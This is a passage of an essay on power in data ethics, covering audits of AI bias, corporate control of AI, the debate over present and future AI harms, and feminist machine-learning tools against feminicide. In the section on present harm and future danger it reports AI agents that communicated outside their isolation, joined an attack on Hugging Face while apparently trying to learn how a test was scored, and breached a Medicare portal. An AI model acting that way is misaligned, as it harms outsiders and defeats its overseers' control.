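These approaches differ from principle-based ethics mainly in emphasis. A list of principles could include a right of appeal, a share in decisions for the people affected, or a requirement to show that a system is needed at all. A law that enforced such a list would meet most of the demands that Green, Vethman and Mühlhoff make. The remaining dispute is over who writes the list. Companies and governments wrote many of the existing lists, but under Monroe-White's definition of emancipatory data science, the affected communities would also have to decide who writes them.

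These approaches differ from utilitarianism partly in substance. Suppose the landlords in the constructed city give up the model and accept everyone again, but keep the right to bring it back at any time. Nobody loses any money, and there are no errors to compare. A utilitarian would object only if the landlords were likely to change their minds or the tenants worried that they might. Someone committed to emancipation would object regardless, because the tenants still depend on the landlords' goodwill.

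Monroe-White's approach differs more from utilitarianism when giving people power leads to a worse result. Suppose the city lets tenants choose between the loan fund and a tenant-run mediation service, and they choose mediation even though it would leave total losses $1 million higher. A utilitarian would call this a mistake unless running the service brought tenants benefits that the figures left out. Under Monroe-White's definition, the choice belongs to the tenants. Her position is most convincing when the tenants bear the extra losses themselves, and much weaker if those losses fall on people who had no vote, such as families hoping to move to the city.

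People who start from questions of power also need utilitarian reasoning and principles once they build something. If the tenants' union published scores for landlords, based on broken heating and withheld deposits, the scores would correct some of the imbalance in information. But the union could also confuse two landlords with the same surname and drive an honest one out of business. It would need to check its error rates, hear appeals and find out whether the scores were making tenants' lives better.

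## How well do the critique's factual claims hold up?

Much of the case for beginning data ethics with power depends on four factual claims: that AI systems serve marginalised groups worse, that these systems reproduce society as it is, that a few companies control them, and that warnings of future danger distract from present harm. Researchers have tested the first claim far more thoroughly than the others.

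### Worse service for marginalised groups

Much of the argument still relies on two older studies, which *Emancipatory Data Science & Artificial Intelligence* cites as evidence of algorithmic harm. In the earlier study, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female. The usual test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (about 80% in one and 86% in another), so a program could score well overall while misclassifying many darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The programs' highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

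Monroe-White describes this as an error rate 43 times higher in "facial recognition software", then discusses police searches that misidentify innocent people. But *Gender Shades* tested only how well programs guess someone's gender, which is a different task from identifying them. Each percentage is also the worst result for that group among the three programs, so the ratio of 43 may not describe any single product. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a 2019 paper, all three companies had greatly reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. The original figures are good evidence of how the software sold in 2017 performed, but they do not describe software in 2026.

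The other study traced a bias to its cause, which outsiders can rarely do because companies keep such software secret. American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared one widely used score with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost, and less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white ones because access to care was unequal. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

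Comparing average scores would not have revealed the problem. Black patients scored slightly higher than white patients on average (the 52nd percentile against the 50th), so the algorithm seemed to give them slightly more priority. But they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active illnesses against 1.2. Unequal access to ordinary care led to unequal access to a programme for the sickest patients, which is a measurable example of structural power.

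### How language models portray people

More recent audits mostly concern language models. Monroe-White's own evidence, including the story of John and Priya, comes from *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024), a study she co-wrote. The researchers collected 500,000 very short stories from five leading models of 2023, using 100 prompts that covered 50 everyday situations at school, at work and in personal life. Each situation had a version with no difference in power, such as an American student who excels in science, and a version with one, such as an American star student who mentors a struggling student. No prompt mentioned race. The researchers estimated characters' race from their first names, using the self-reported race of 27 million Florida voters.

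In the stories with no power difference, between 71% and 84% of characters were white, depending on the model and setting, compared with about 59% of the American population. Other groups appeared much more often when a character needed help. The table shows how often the five models together used some common names in the school stories.

| Name | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|
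| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 134 |
| Priya | 52 | 21 |
| Amari | 1,251 | 2 |

In the language models' stories about school, Maria was 37 times as likely to be the struggling student as the star, while Sarah was nearly twice as likely to be the star as the struggling student. Priya and Amari also did well at school, but only because one model, Google's PaLM 2, tended to cast them that way. In the workplace stories, Priya was the subordinate all 490 times she appeared.

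The most dramatic ratios need careful interpretation. In a later summary, Shieh and colleagues report that Claude wrote Juan as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star student once. Two more stories with Juan as the star would have cut that ratio by two-thirds without changing the pattern much. Models also repeat certain names when given the same prompt 1,000 times, so the stories are not independent evidence.

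The wording of the prompts could explain part of the result. If a prompt describes only the star student as American, a model may infer that the other student is foreign. Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, another study that Monroe-White co-wrote. They first searched the same 500,000 stories for characters with a nationality other than American. These characters were subordinate 8,919 times and dominant 145 times, a ratio of 61.5 to one. No African nationality appeared in a dominant role. Italians accounted for 42% of the dominant mentions, and nearly all of them were teaching someone to cook Italian food.

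The team then used a newer model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to write 1,500 stories for each of 195 countries, 292,500 in all, with the dominant character coming from that country. The subordinate character had a different nationality in only 172 stories. The United States accounted for 21 of these, the most of any country, followed by the Netherlands with six. The wording therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because the same wording rarely had this effect when the prompt named another country.

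Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that the change of model made little difference, but the newer model may be considerably better. They compare its rate for American prompts, 1.4%, with 1.8% in the older stories. Half of the older stories, however, came from prompts with no subordinate character, and in the other half the rate was about 3.6%. The newer model still relied on stereotypes when the main character came from a developing country. "Bustling market" and "mango tree" were typical phrases in those stories, while "final exam" was typical of stories about richer countries. One story has a salesman working in Kabul, where insurance is "a foreign concept to many".

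*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) examines more recent models, using about 650,000 stories in 10 languages from 23 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as religion or income, and left the model to invent the rest. The researchers looked for traits that appeared together at least twice as often as expected, then asked 247 people in Britain which pairings reinforced a harmful stereotype. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful pairings and roughly 200 harmless ones. Ten models made high-income characters Jewish unusually often, and all 23 tended to give non-binary characters jobs in the arts.

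The same generation of models scores almost perfectly on the standard tests of bias. Claude Opus scored 99.7% on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions. Recognising a stereotype in a test is evidently easier than avoiding it over thousands of stories, and more capable models were no better at avoiding it. About half of the harmful pairings appeared in at most two languages, so a company that tests its model only in English will miss many of them. Telling a model to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful pairings, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

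These results have limits too. Most of the researchers work for Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, and British raters may misjudge what is harmful in Hindi or Arabic. A trait can also double in frequency and still be rare. If 1% of all characters were Jewish and 2% of rich ones were, the pairing could count, although few readers would notice it.

Biased answers could do more direct damage in medicine. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, an audit of ten models, researchers changed the demographic labels on real, anonymised case reports. ChatGPT-4o's recommendations shifted significantly, with a "bias rate" of 90%, but the researchers warn that this figure does not directly predict clinical errors. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, graders compared answers to pairs of questions that differed in the patient's identity. They thought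 91% of the pairs should have received the same answer, but most of the answers differed in content. Some of the variation may be chance, since a chatbot rarely answers the same question the same way twice.

The claim of worse treatment is well supported for many systems, but the amount of harm is often unknown. Obermeyer and colleagues could estimate how many places in a programme Black patients were missing out on, but researchers who count stereotypes in stories have not measured how reading them affects people. Shieh and colleagues rely on experiments on "stereotype threat", in which reminding people of a stereotype about their group lowers their test scores, but some large attempts to repeat those experiments have found little or no effect.

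### "Status quo machines"

In 2024, Klein and D'Ignazio called AI models "status quo machines" for two reasons. The models are trained on records of an unequal past, and they draw their output from the centre of a probability distribution, whereas feminists often learn more from the outliers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and usually picks one of the more likely ones. If most of the software developers in its training text are white men, it will tend to portray developers as white men.

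This account explains some of the bias in the stories, but the five older models also exaggerated an existing hierarchy, which is arguably worse than reproducing it. About a quarter of doctors in the United States were born abroad, yet these models hardly ever wrote about a foreign doctor treating an American.

Repetitive output does not always come from the past, either. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) generated 20,000 stories with four current models and found that 11 words occurred in 88.3% of them. The words included the names Elias and Elara, as well as lighthouses and clockmakers. According to a summary of the paper, these words are uncommon in published literature and in the text that models learn from first, but they do appear in preference data, the examples of better and worse answers that companies use later in training. All the stories came from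 five prompts, so some repetition was likely. But the repetition of these particular words probably results from the companies' choice of training data, and a different choice might remove it.

Predictive systems depend on similar choices. The health algorithm preserved an old inequality because its designers chose to predict the cost of care. If they had predicted illness instead, the same kind of software could have directed more help to Black patients.

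Social bias is a separate question from whether AI models can produce anything new, and recent mathematics is strong evidence that they can. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026), and Michael Rubinstein also confirmed it with computer checks in "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

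Nobody had written this proof before, so Claude could not have copied it from the training data. A long argument can reach a new conclusion even if each step is fairly ordinary. Mathematicians can also let a model try many unlikely approaches, because a checker will reject the ones that fail.

Given this result, "status quo machines" is a poor description of what AI can discover. Klein and D'Ignazio's social complaint still holds, though, because the phrase fairly describes how many models portray people by default. There is no equivalent of Lean for a story about a software developer, so no automatic check rejects the version with John and Priya. The problem itself also came from a person, Bernhard Riemann, and choosing a good question may be harder for AI than answering one. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?", the research group Epoch AI (November 2026) tried six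 recent models on tasks from its own work. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

### Who controls AI?

Klein and D'Ignazio also wrote of the "near-total 'capture'" of AI research and deployment by corporations. Spending figures support this claim. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Fortune, October 2026, "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree..."). Some of that money has nothing to do with AI, but no university or charity could come close to matching it. Even Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has to buy computing power from others. It has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Fortune, November 2026, "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...").

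The best counterevidence comes from open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and adapt the model without going through its developer. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A tenants' union with some technical help could therefore use a model that would have been among the best in the world earlier in the year.

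But using a model wouldn't let the union decide how it is made. The union would depend on a large company to train the next version and to keep giving it away, and Amazon is one of the four big spenders. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

Adding more companies would not necessarily bring more variety. The 23 models in *StereoTales* came from 10 providers, yet a quarter of the harmful pairings appeared in at least half the models. Le Jeune and colleagues suspect the companies share much of their training data and many of their methods. Hamilton and Mimno likewise found little difference between the four models they tested.

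Companies also control much of the evidence about their own products. Nguyen and colleagues could not go back to many of the models behind the original 500,000 stories because developers had taken them offline. Anthropic gave the independent evaluator METR internal data for "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026", published in November 2026. But the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but the public still has to rely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

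As Klein and D'Ignazio say, a few companies control the development of the most advanced AI, but those companies have much less control over who uses models that are a few months older.

### Present harm and future danger

Klein and D'Ignazio contrast powerful people who warn of "future hypothetical harm", such as AI that develops nuclear weapons, with women, queer people and people of colour who document what AI is doing now. Mühlhoff similarly regards talk of AI takeover as a distraction. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the argument at length in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance humans, and longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

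Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics and inspired much of the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual task. In their view, companies that promise to save humanity from a dangerous technology while building it can present themselves as guardians of safety, which helps them avoid responsibility for biased systems, badly paid workers and their own growing power. Gebru and Torres also argue, on engineering grounds, that developers should build systems with a defined purpose, because nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything.

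Critics have mostly attacked the grouping. Ozy Brennan objected in the magazine Asterisk that the grouping treats movements with different beliefs as one. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend a left-wing version of transhumanism, likened the theory to a conspiracy theory. Another problem is that a longtermist's warning about AI could be correct whatever its origins, just as the eugenicists' statistical methods remain useful.

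Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim directly in "Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms" (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people headlines about AI's potential for catastrophe, its present effects or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it does not show how governments and charities divide their money and staff between the two problems.

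Events in 2026 have made the word "hypothetical" harder to defend. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR (August 2026), in "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test. In June, an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age (November 2026), "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach".

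AI agents have therefore already escaped their developers' control, at least temporarily, and harmed outsiders, so a critic can no longer dismiss the whole subject as science fiction. But trying to learn how a test works is very different from trying to rule the world, and permanent loss of control and mass deaths are still forecasts.

The incidents also support part of Gebru and Torres's case. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test of what the agents could do, as one might expect if nobody can fully test such open-ended systems. Hugging Face and the Australian government had no say in whether OpenAI ran these agents, just as Mary Louis had no say in whether her landlord used SafeRent.

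People worried about present harm and people worried about future danger can now use some of the same remedies. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards ("California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards", Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The same month, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued to block further development of the most advanced models, using company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity as an argument against the companies ("OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development", Claims Journal, November 2026).

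Gebru and Torres still have reason to suspect self-interest. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability ("OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get", The Next Web, November 2026). Such limits might reduce a real danger, but the companies would be helping to write their own rules, and the limits would do nothing for a tenant with a low screening score. A regulator with a fixed budget may have to choose between studying superintelligence and studying tenant screening. To show that one is crowding out the other, critics would need evidence of how regulators spend their time and money.

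## What happens when a machine-learning tool is built on feminist principles?

Companies made most of the AI systems discussed so far, and the people they were used to judge had no say in their design. Data Against Feminicide instead builds machine-learning tools for activists who keep records of women killed because of their gender. The project began in 2019 and 2020. Catherine D'Ignazio leads it with Isadora Cruxên, Silvana Fumega and Helena Suárez Val, who keeps her own count of these killings in Uruguay. They try to follow the principles of data feminism, so the project shows what those principles mean for people who choose training data, set thresholds and keep servers running.

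### Why activists keep their own count

Feminicide is the gender-related killing of women, whether by partners and relatives or by others, such as a client who murders a sex worker. The sociologist Diana Russell coined the related word "femicide" in testimony to an international tribunal in 1976, according to *Femicide in the United States*. In *Feminicide and counterdata production*, D'Ignazio, Cruxên and colleagues (2022) explain that Latin American activists and scholars later introduced *feminicidio* to include the state's part in letting such killings happen.

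A homicide record may give the victim's sex, but classifying a death as feminicide also requires knowing who killed her and what happened before the killing. Official data lack this context for four in ten killings of women, according to *Understudied and underaddressed*. The United States has no separate crime of feminicide, and local police do not have to send their figures to the FBI. The FBI's 2021 report estimated that 4,970 women and girls had been murdered, but fewer than 63% of police agencies had supplied data. The FBI attributed a third of these deaths to an intimate partner, whereas estimates that combine several sources put the share at half.

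In Brazil, a project called Uma por Uma recorded dozens more gender-related killings than the authorities had classified as feminicides. Officials may have misjudged some cases, and the activists may have used a wider definition, so the larger count is not necessarily more accurate. But it gives the public specific cases to ask about.

In June 2015, hundreds of thousands of people protested in Buenos Aires under the slogan *Ni una menos* ("not one woman less"). One of their demands was a national register of feminicides. Many activists have started their own registers, including María Salguero, who has kept one for Mexico since 2016. In the Reimagining the Internet interview *Do You Want to Use Data to Fight for Justice?*, D'Ignazio said that Salguero spends two to four hours a day searching the news and records more than 100 details about each case. Many details come from tabloids, whose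 reports are often sensational and sometimes wrong, so she has to check them against other sources.

D'Ignazio and colleagues interviewed 15 people from ten such projects in six countries. Nine of the projects used news reports, although the activists complained that journalists blamed victims and left out basic facts. Suárez Val's search query combined words for violent death with words for women. It included the phrase "man dressed as a woman" because she knew newspapers misdescribe trans victims. Even careful searches brought up deaths in other countries and killings unrelated to gender, and someone had to read about each one to rule it out. Google Alerts, which emails people new search results, often repeated stories and missed small local papers.

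### From a news search to an email

Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues describe the project's main tool, a more specialised version of Google Alerts, in *News as Data for Activists*. A group of activists chooses a language, a region and a search query. Every day, the system runs the query through Google Alerts, NewsCatcher (a paid service) and Media Cloud (an academic archive that follows more than 60,000 online news sources). It then downloads the matching pages and extracts each article's text and publication date.

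A classifier next estimates the probability that an article describes a feminicide. In the first pilot, the team used logistic regression, a simple statistical method that gives positive or negative weights to features of a text, such as particular words, and converts their sum into a probability. The system keeps articles that score above 0.75, unless the group has set a different threshold. Choosing the threshold is partly a moral decision, because with a lower one activists would miss fewer deaths but would have to read more irrelevant stories about violence.

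Other software then picks out names, ages and dates. It compares these details, along with headlines and publication dates, to group articles that seem to be about the same killing. Activists had asked for help with this because reading about one death again and again was exhausting. Finally, the system emails the activist group a list of links.

The English and Spanish classifiers each learned from only about 400 articles labelled by hand. In *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection*, Dogan (2022) reports a test of the pilot model on 74 other articles. It classified 81% of them correctly and found 93% of those about feminicide. It therefore made about 14 errors. At most five were missed articles about feminicide, and the rest were false alarms, which waste time but do not leave anyone out of the record. With so few articles, these percentages are only rough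 estimates.

By 2022, twenty-six groups had set up almost 100 searches, and the system was processing about 100,000 articles a day. Bhargava and colleagues give figures for two of the groups, from which we can work out how much each had left to read.

| | Women Count USA | Mumalá (Argentina) |
|---|---|---|
| Articles matching the query each day | about 15,000 | about 800 |
| Share the classifier keeps | 0.94% | 9% |
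| Articles left to read each day | about 141 | about 72 |

The tool probably helps the American group more by letting it cover thousands of local papers than by saving hours of work. Activists used to search far fewer sources and had never tried to read 15,000 articles a day, which would take one person almost 42 hours even at ten seconds each. The group still has a lot to read, at 141 articles a day. The FBI's figure for 2021 works out at about 14 murdered women and girls a day, so many of those articles must be repeats, follow-up reports or false alarms. Grouping the articles reduces the repetition, but Bhargava and colleagues do not report how many of the articles the tool keeps are about feminicide.

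Users were enthusiastic. Dawn Wilcox, the school nurse who runs Women Count USA, reported finding 38 cases in one week, "from sources I had never seen before". An Argentine group, Mujeres de Negro Rosario, said the alerts saved time and reduced emotional strain. These comments are good evidence that the tool is useful, but they come from groups that chose to try it, and nobody measured what the same activists would have found with their old methods.

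The system had about 40 active groups by spring 2024 and now also works in Portuguese and Swahili. Data Against Feminicide warns in its user guide that the classifiers may work badly outside the regions their training articles came from. According to Northeastern University, the same approach now helps groups that track mass shootings, anti-trans violence and the criminalisation of pregnancy.

### The victims the first classifier missed

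Seven groups tested the alerts for eight weeks in the spring of 2021. Each week, they rated their agreement that the tools had made finding and recording cases easier or less taxing, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Dogan reports an average of 3.86 for the four groups that tracked all feminicides in a country or region. The average was 2.83 for a group tracking killings of Black women, 2.75 for one tracking Black women who died in encounters with police, and 2.55 for one tracking missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls. These three groups sometimes received no relevant articles, or so many irrelevant ones that the alerts added to their work. Bhargava and colleagues report similar problems for groups tracking killings of trans people.

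The average across all seven groups, weighted equally, is about 3.4, on the favourable side of neutral. An evaluation that reported only this average would have hidden the failure, just as the General Motors court overlooked Black women.

The failure had several possible causes. The training articles may have included too few Black and Indigenous victims, and journalists may describe their deaths differently. Articles often leave out a victim's race or misgender her, so the classifier lacks correct information. Some killings never reach the news. Some Black and Indigenous media publish only in print, as PDFs or through Facebook groups, which the system can't search.

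In response, the team built new datasets and two-stage models. For police killings, they trained one classifier on all the articles to recognise police violence, and a second only on articles about police violence to separate killings of women that the activists counted as feminicide from other cases. A model trained mostly on domestic killings may rely on words such as "husband", which a report of a police shooting is unlikely to contain. The second classifier can instead learn what distinguishes feminicide from other cases of police violence.

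*Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) describes collecting new examples to target the models' weaknesses, then judging the results with activists as well as statistics. Bhargava and colleagues report that the specialised models returned a much higher share of relevant articles in early evaluations. The models still cannot find a death that no journalist reported.

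Dogan concludes that participation cannot fully prevent this kind of failure. The project had worked with activists from the start, yet its first classifier still worked less well for groups tracking Black and Indigenous victims. But participation helped the team discover the problem. A standard audit would have compared error rates by the victim's race, but many of the articles did not mention race. The activists knew which deaths they were looking for and could tell the team that the alerts were missing them.

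### What activists would not automate

The researchers had considered a system that would automatically find cases, verify them and enter them in a database. The activists objected, as D'Ignazio recalls in MIT News' *3 Questions*. They saw themselves as witnesses to these deaths and thought the emotional burden was central to the work. They also wanted a person to decide whether each case was a feminicide, because laws and activist groups define the term differently. One group in Colombia, for example, has separate categories for violence against migrants and violence linked to the drug trade.

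The system therefore decides which articles activists see but leaves the record-keeping to them. In *Data activism against feminicide*, Cruxên, Jungs de Almeida and D'Ignazio (2023) say that the tools should "reduce, not replace" activists' labour. The classifier still has a good deal of influence, since an activist cannot reconsider an article she never sees. Developers at Northeastern are also experimenting with automatic summaries, which could spare activists distressing details but might omit facts they need to judge a case.

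In late 2021, Media Cloud broke down, and the alerts delivered no content for more than three months. Many users left. The groups had kept their own databases, because the project does not collect or pool their data, as Ars Electronica notes. But the servers belonged to researchers at MIT and Northeastern, and the activists could not restart the service themselves. The project only partly meets Monroe-White's definition of emancipatory data science. Activists decide what to search for and record, but universities control the equipment and depend on grants to maintain it. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled who should own and govern the system as it grows.

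### Labelling the news together

In December 2024, the project began a series of workshops on how journalists report feminicide. The aim was to create a set of articles labelled for good and bad reporting. These articles might later support a tool, such as one that warns editors about victim-blaming or helps activists hold newspapers to account. By October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries had taken part, most of whom worked in journalism or on gender-related violence.

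On commercial platforms, annotators usually apply labels that someone else has defined. In this project, the researchers drafted a list of labels from existing reporting guidelines and asked participants to change it. According to *Reimagining Data Work*, 50 people attended the first workshop, held online in English, Spanish and Portuguese. In small groups, they read one to three articles, labelled them individually and compared their answers. At the end, they honoured victims and survivors and did a breathing exercise.

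A single list did not work for everyone. The draft gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language, but some readers understood the Spanish version as *crimen pasional*, a phrase people have long used to excuse feminicide. Participants also disagreed about whether an article should give the exact location of a killing, partly because countries document crimes differently.

The organisers therefore held separate workshops in Spanish, with about 30 people, and English, with 14. They call this "bounding" context, which means deciding what participants must have in common, such as a language or a region, before they try to agree on labels. They aimed for a "tactical consensus", a negotiated agreement that is good enough for a particular tool in a particular setting. The software needs consistent labels, but the organisers do not claim that these labels are right everywhere.

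A discussion of a Cuban article shows how this worked. The article said a man had killed a young woman with "several machete blows" in a poor settlement. One participant had labelled the phrase sensational. Another pointed out that reporters often name the weapon when the people involved are poor, which makes the whole community look violent. A participant familiar with Puerto Rico added that nearly all recent feminicides there involved guns. The first participant concluded that the phrase was also an example of "othering", and suggested widening that label to include it. A majority vote would have settled on a label without recording this reasoning.

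Participants in a European group disagreed about an article that described a killing at length. They found the detail excessive, but one of them, a researcher, had used similar details to understand how a man had controlled his victim. The group decided that the list needed separate labels for sensational language and too much information.

Participants in the English workshop found it harder to agree. They shared a language but not much context, as they lived in countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya. An Egyptian participant explained that English-language reports of feminicide in the region were usually more progressive than Arabic ones, so a dataset in English alone would be misleading.

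Tactical consensus is a sensible way to handle such differences, but these workshops were a fairly easy test of it because the participants shared feminist commitments, as the researchers acknowledge. They would probably have found it harder to agree with an editor who defends explicit headlines. The method is also slow. Splitting the workshops doubled the organising work, and the team is still considering whether it can manage a Portuguese one. The researchers have not compared the labels with those of ordinary paid annotators, so they don't yet know whether the extra work produces better data.

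### Paying the participants

The first workshop was unpaid. In the second round, participants received $60 and those who led discussion groups received $100. Afterwards, 28 people continued labelling articles on their own. Each received $40, plus between $50 and $150 for labelling five or more articles.

The organisers wanted to pay people without treating them as piece-workers. Someone who labelled one article received $40, while someone who labelled 60, the highest number, received at most $190, or about $3.17 per article. This rewarded people for joining, but the most committed participants earned the least per article. A flat rate per article would have avoided this, but it would also have encouraged people to rush through accounts of violent deaths.

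When participants started this stage, they knew they would be paid for it but not how much. The organisers considered asking them about the amounts but decided against it because budgets and university rules left little to negotiate. This is understandable, but participants who could help to define "othering" had no say over their own pay. International transfers caused delays, and some researchers had to advance the money themselves. Feedback was mostly positive, although the organisers recognise that unhappy participants may have kept quiet.

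Participants also worried that the planned AI system would make stories more alike or introduce false information. One hoped that people would learn so much from labelling the articles that the system "may ultimately be unnecessary". The organisers take this possibility seriously and treat the workshops as worthwhile even if no tool results. That is reasonable for an educational project, but it also makes it hard for the project to fail, so it helps to judge the learning and the technology separately. In a survey, participants gave an average rating of 4.6 out of 5 when asked whether they had gained knowledge relevant to their own work.

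### Restorative and transformative data science

In *Counting Feminicide*, D'Ignazio (2024) calls the activists' approach "restorative/transformative data science". Restoration means dealing with the immediate consequences of violence by helping communities heal and regain their dignity and rights. Transformation means ending the conditions that make the violence possible. In a review of the book, Yuce (2026) contrasts this approach with "responsible data science", which often tries to reduce harm but leaves companies and states in control of the data. D'Ignazio does not think that data can do this work alone, and mocks the idea by opening one chapter with an invented news item announcing that an "MIT professor has solved feminicide".

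The clearest example of restoration comes from the Sovereign Bodies Institute, which records missing and murdered Indigenous people. Its founder, Annita Lucchesi, told D'Ignazio and colleagues about a woman who cried at the thought of seeing her mother's name in the database. The mother had lived her life thinking nobody valued her, so being counted at last "meant everything to her". Other families have contacted activists to make sure their relatives are included. These accounts are evidence that a database can comfort people, though relatives who dislike the idea are less likely to get in touch.

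Restoration resembles the ethics of care, and transformation resembles the analysis of structural power. D'Ignazio is right that activists can pursue both, but each aim needs different evidence. A daughter can say whether the record of her mother's death helped her, but she can't tell from her own experience whether the record made other women safer. Using one name for both aims makes it easy to treat success at restoration as progress on transformation.

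### A tool inside the courts

AymurAI is a similar project that works with the state. DataGénero, a feminist organisation in Argentina, developed it with Criminal Court 10 in Buenos Aires, which has had an open-data policy since 2016. The name comes from the Quechua word for "harvest". Court rulings contain useful facts about gender-based violence, but they are long and difficult to compare. According to A+ Alliance's *Global Directory*, AymurAI extracts these facts into a dataset that officials can check and publish.

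Because rulings also contain sensitive information about victims, AymurAI runs on the court's own computers without an internet connection, and does not use a large language model. *When data makes a difference* (2025), from the Swedish university KTH, reports that several criminal courts in Argentina and prosecutors in Costa Rica use it. Ivana Feldfeber, who heads DataGénero, says that court staff find it easy to use. She, the KTH computer scientist Marianela Ciolfi Felice and others describe AymurAI's development in "Doing the Feminist Work in AI" (2025).

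The two tools miss different information. Rulings can include details that journalists leave out, such as earlier violence by the same man, and they cover abuse that did not end in death. But they exist only for cases that reached a judge. The news includes unsolved killings and killings that police have not treated as feminicide, but editors favour victims they find interesting. A country that used both sources could find cases that it would miss with only one.

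The tools also differ in who controls them. An installed copy of AymurAI should keep working if DataGénero runs out of money, so courts are less exposed to the kind of outage that stopped the email alerts. But the court decides what to publish, so AymurAI depends on officials who are willing to release their figures. Activists can use Data Against Feminicide to challenge a government that hides its figures.

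### Do the tools change policy or reduce violence?

Supporters hope that the tools will help people find more cases, that better records will persuade officials to act, and that the resulting policies will prevent violence. The published results mostly concern the first step, and even those are largely users' opinions. A better test would need fairly few resources.

Suppose one volunteer searches by hand for a month and finds 80 killings, another uses the alerts and finds 90, and 60 killings are on both lists. The alerts found 60 of the 80 killings on the first list, or three-quarters. If they found three-quarters of all killings, the true total would be 90 divided by 0.75, or 120. Together, the volunteers found 110, so they probably missed about ten. This method, called capture-recapture, would give too low a total here because both volunteers rely on the news and would miss the same unreported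 deaths. A list from hospitals or families would make the estimate more reliable.

To show that the data affected policy, researchers would need evidence that officials did something because of it. They could look for laws, budgets or police procedures that cite an activist database, interview the officials responsible, and compare places that had such a database with similar places that did not. D'Ignazio told MIT News that reporters now treat activists as authorities on feminicide, which suggests that the activists' records influence public debate. She also notes that almost every Latin American country now has a law on femicide or feminicide. The protest movement deserves much of the credit for these laws. Many of them are older than the email alerts and AymurAI, so they cannot be evidence that the tools work.

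It would be harder still to show that the tools reduce violence. D'Ignazio says that nobody can tell whether feminicide is rising or falling in Latin America, because governments do not collect consistent figures. The email alerts could also create a false trend. If 500 women were killed in each of two years, a group that found 60% of the cases in the first year, then adopted the alerts and found 80% in the second, would report an increase from 300 to 400. To avoid this mistake, groups would have to record how they found each case and compare only those they would have found without the alerts.

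Definitions cause a similar problem. *Strategies to overcome barriers to the statistical representation of femicide data* calls unified definitions an essential first step, while the activists want to allow several. Databases could mostly meet both needs by recording the underlying facts separately, such as the killer's relationship to the victim and any earlier threats. Researchers could then apply one definition to every country while local groups kept their own.

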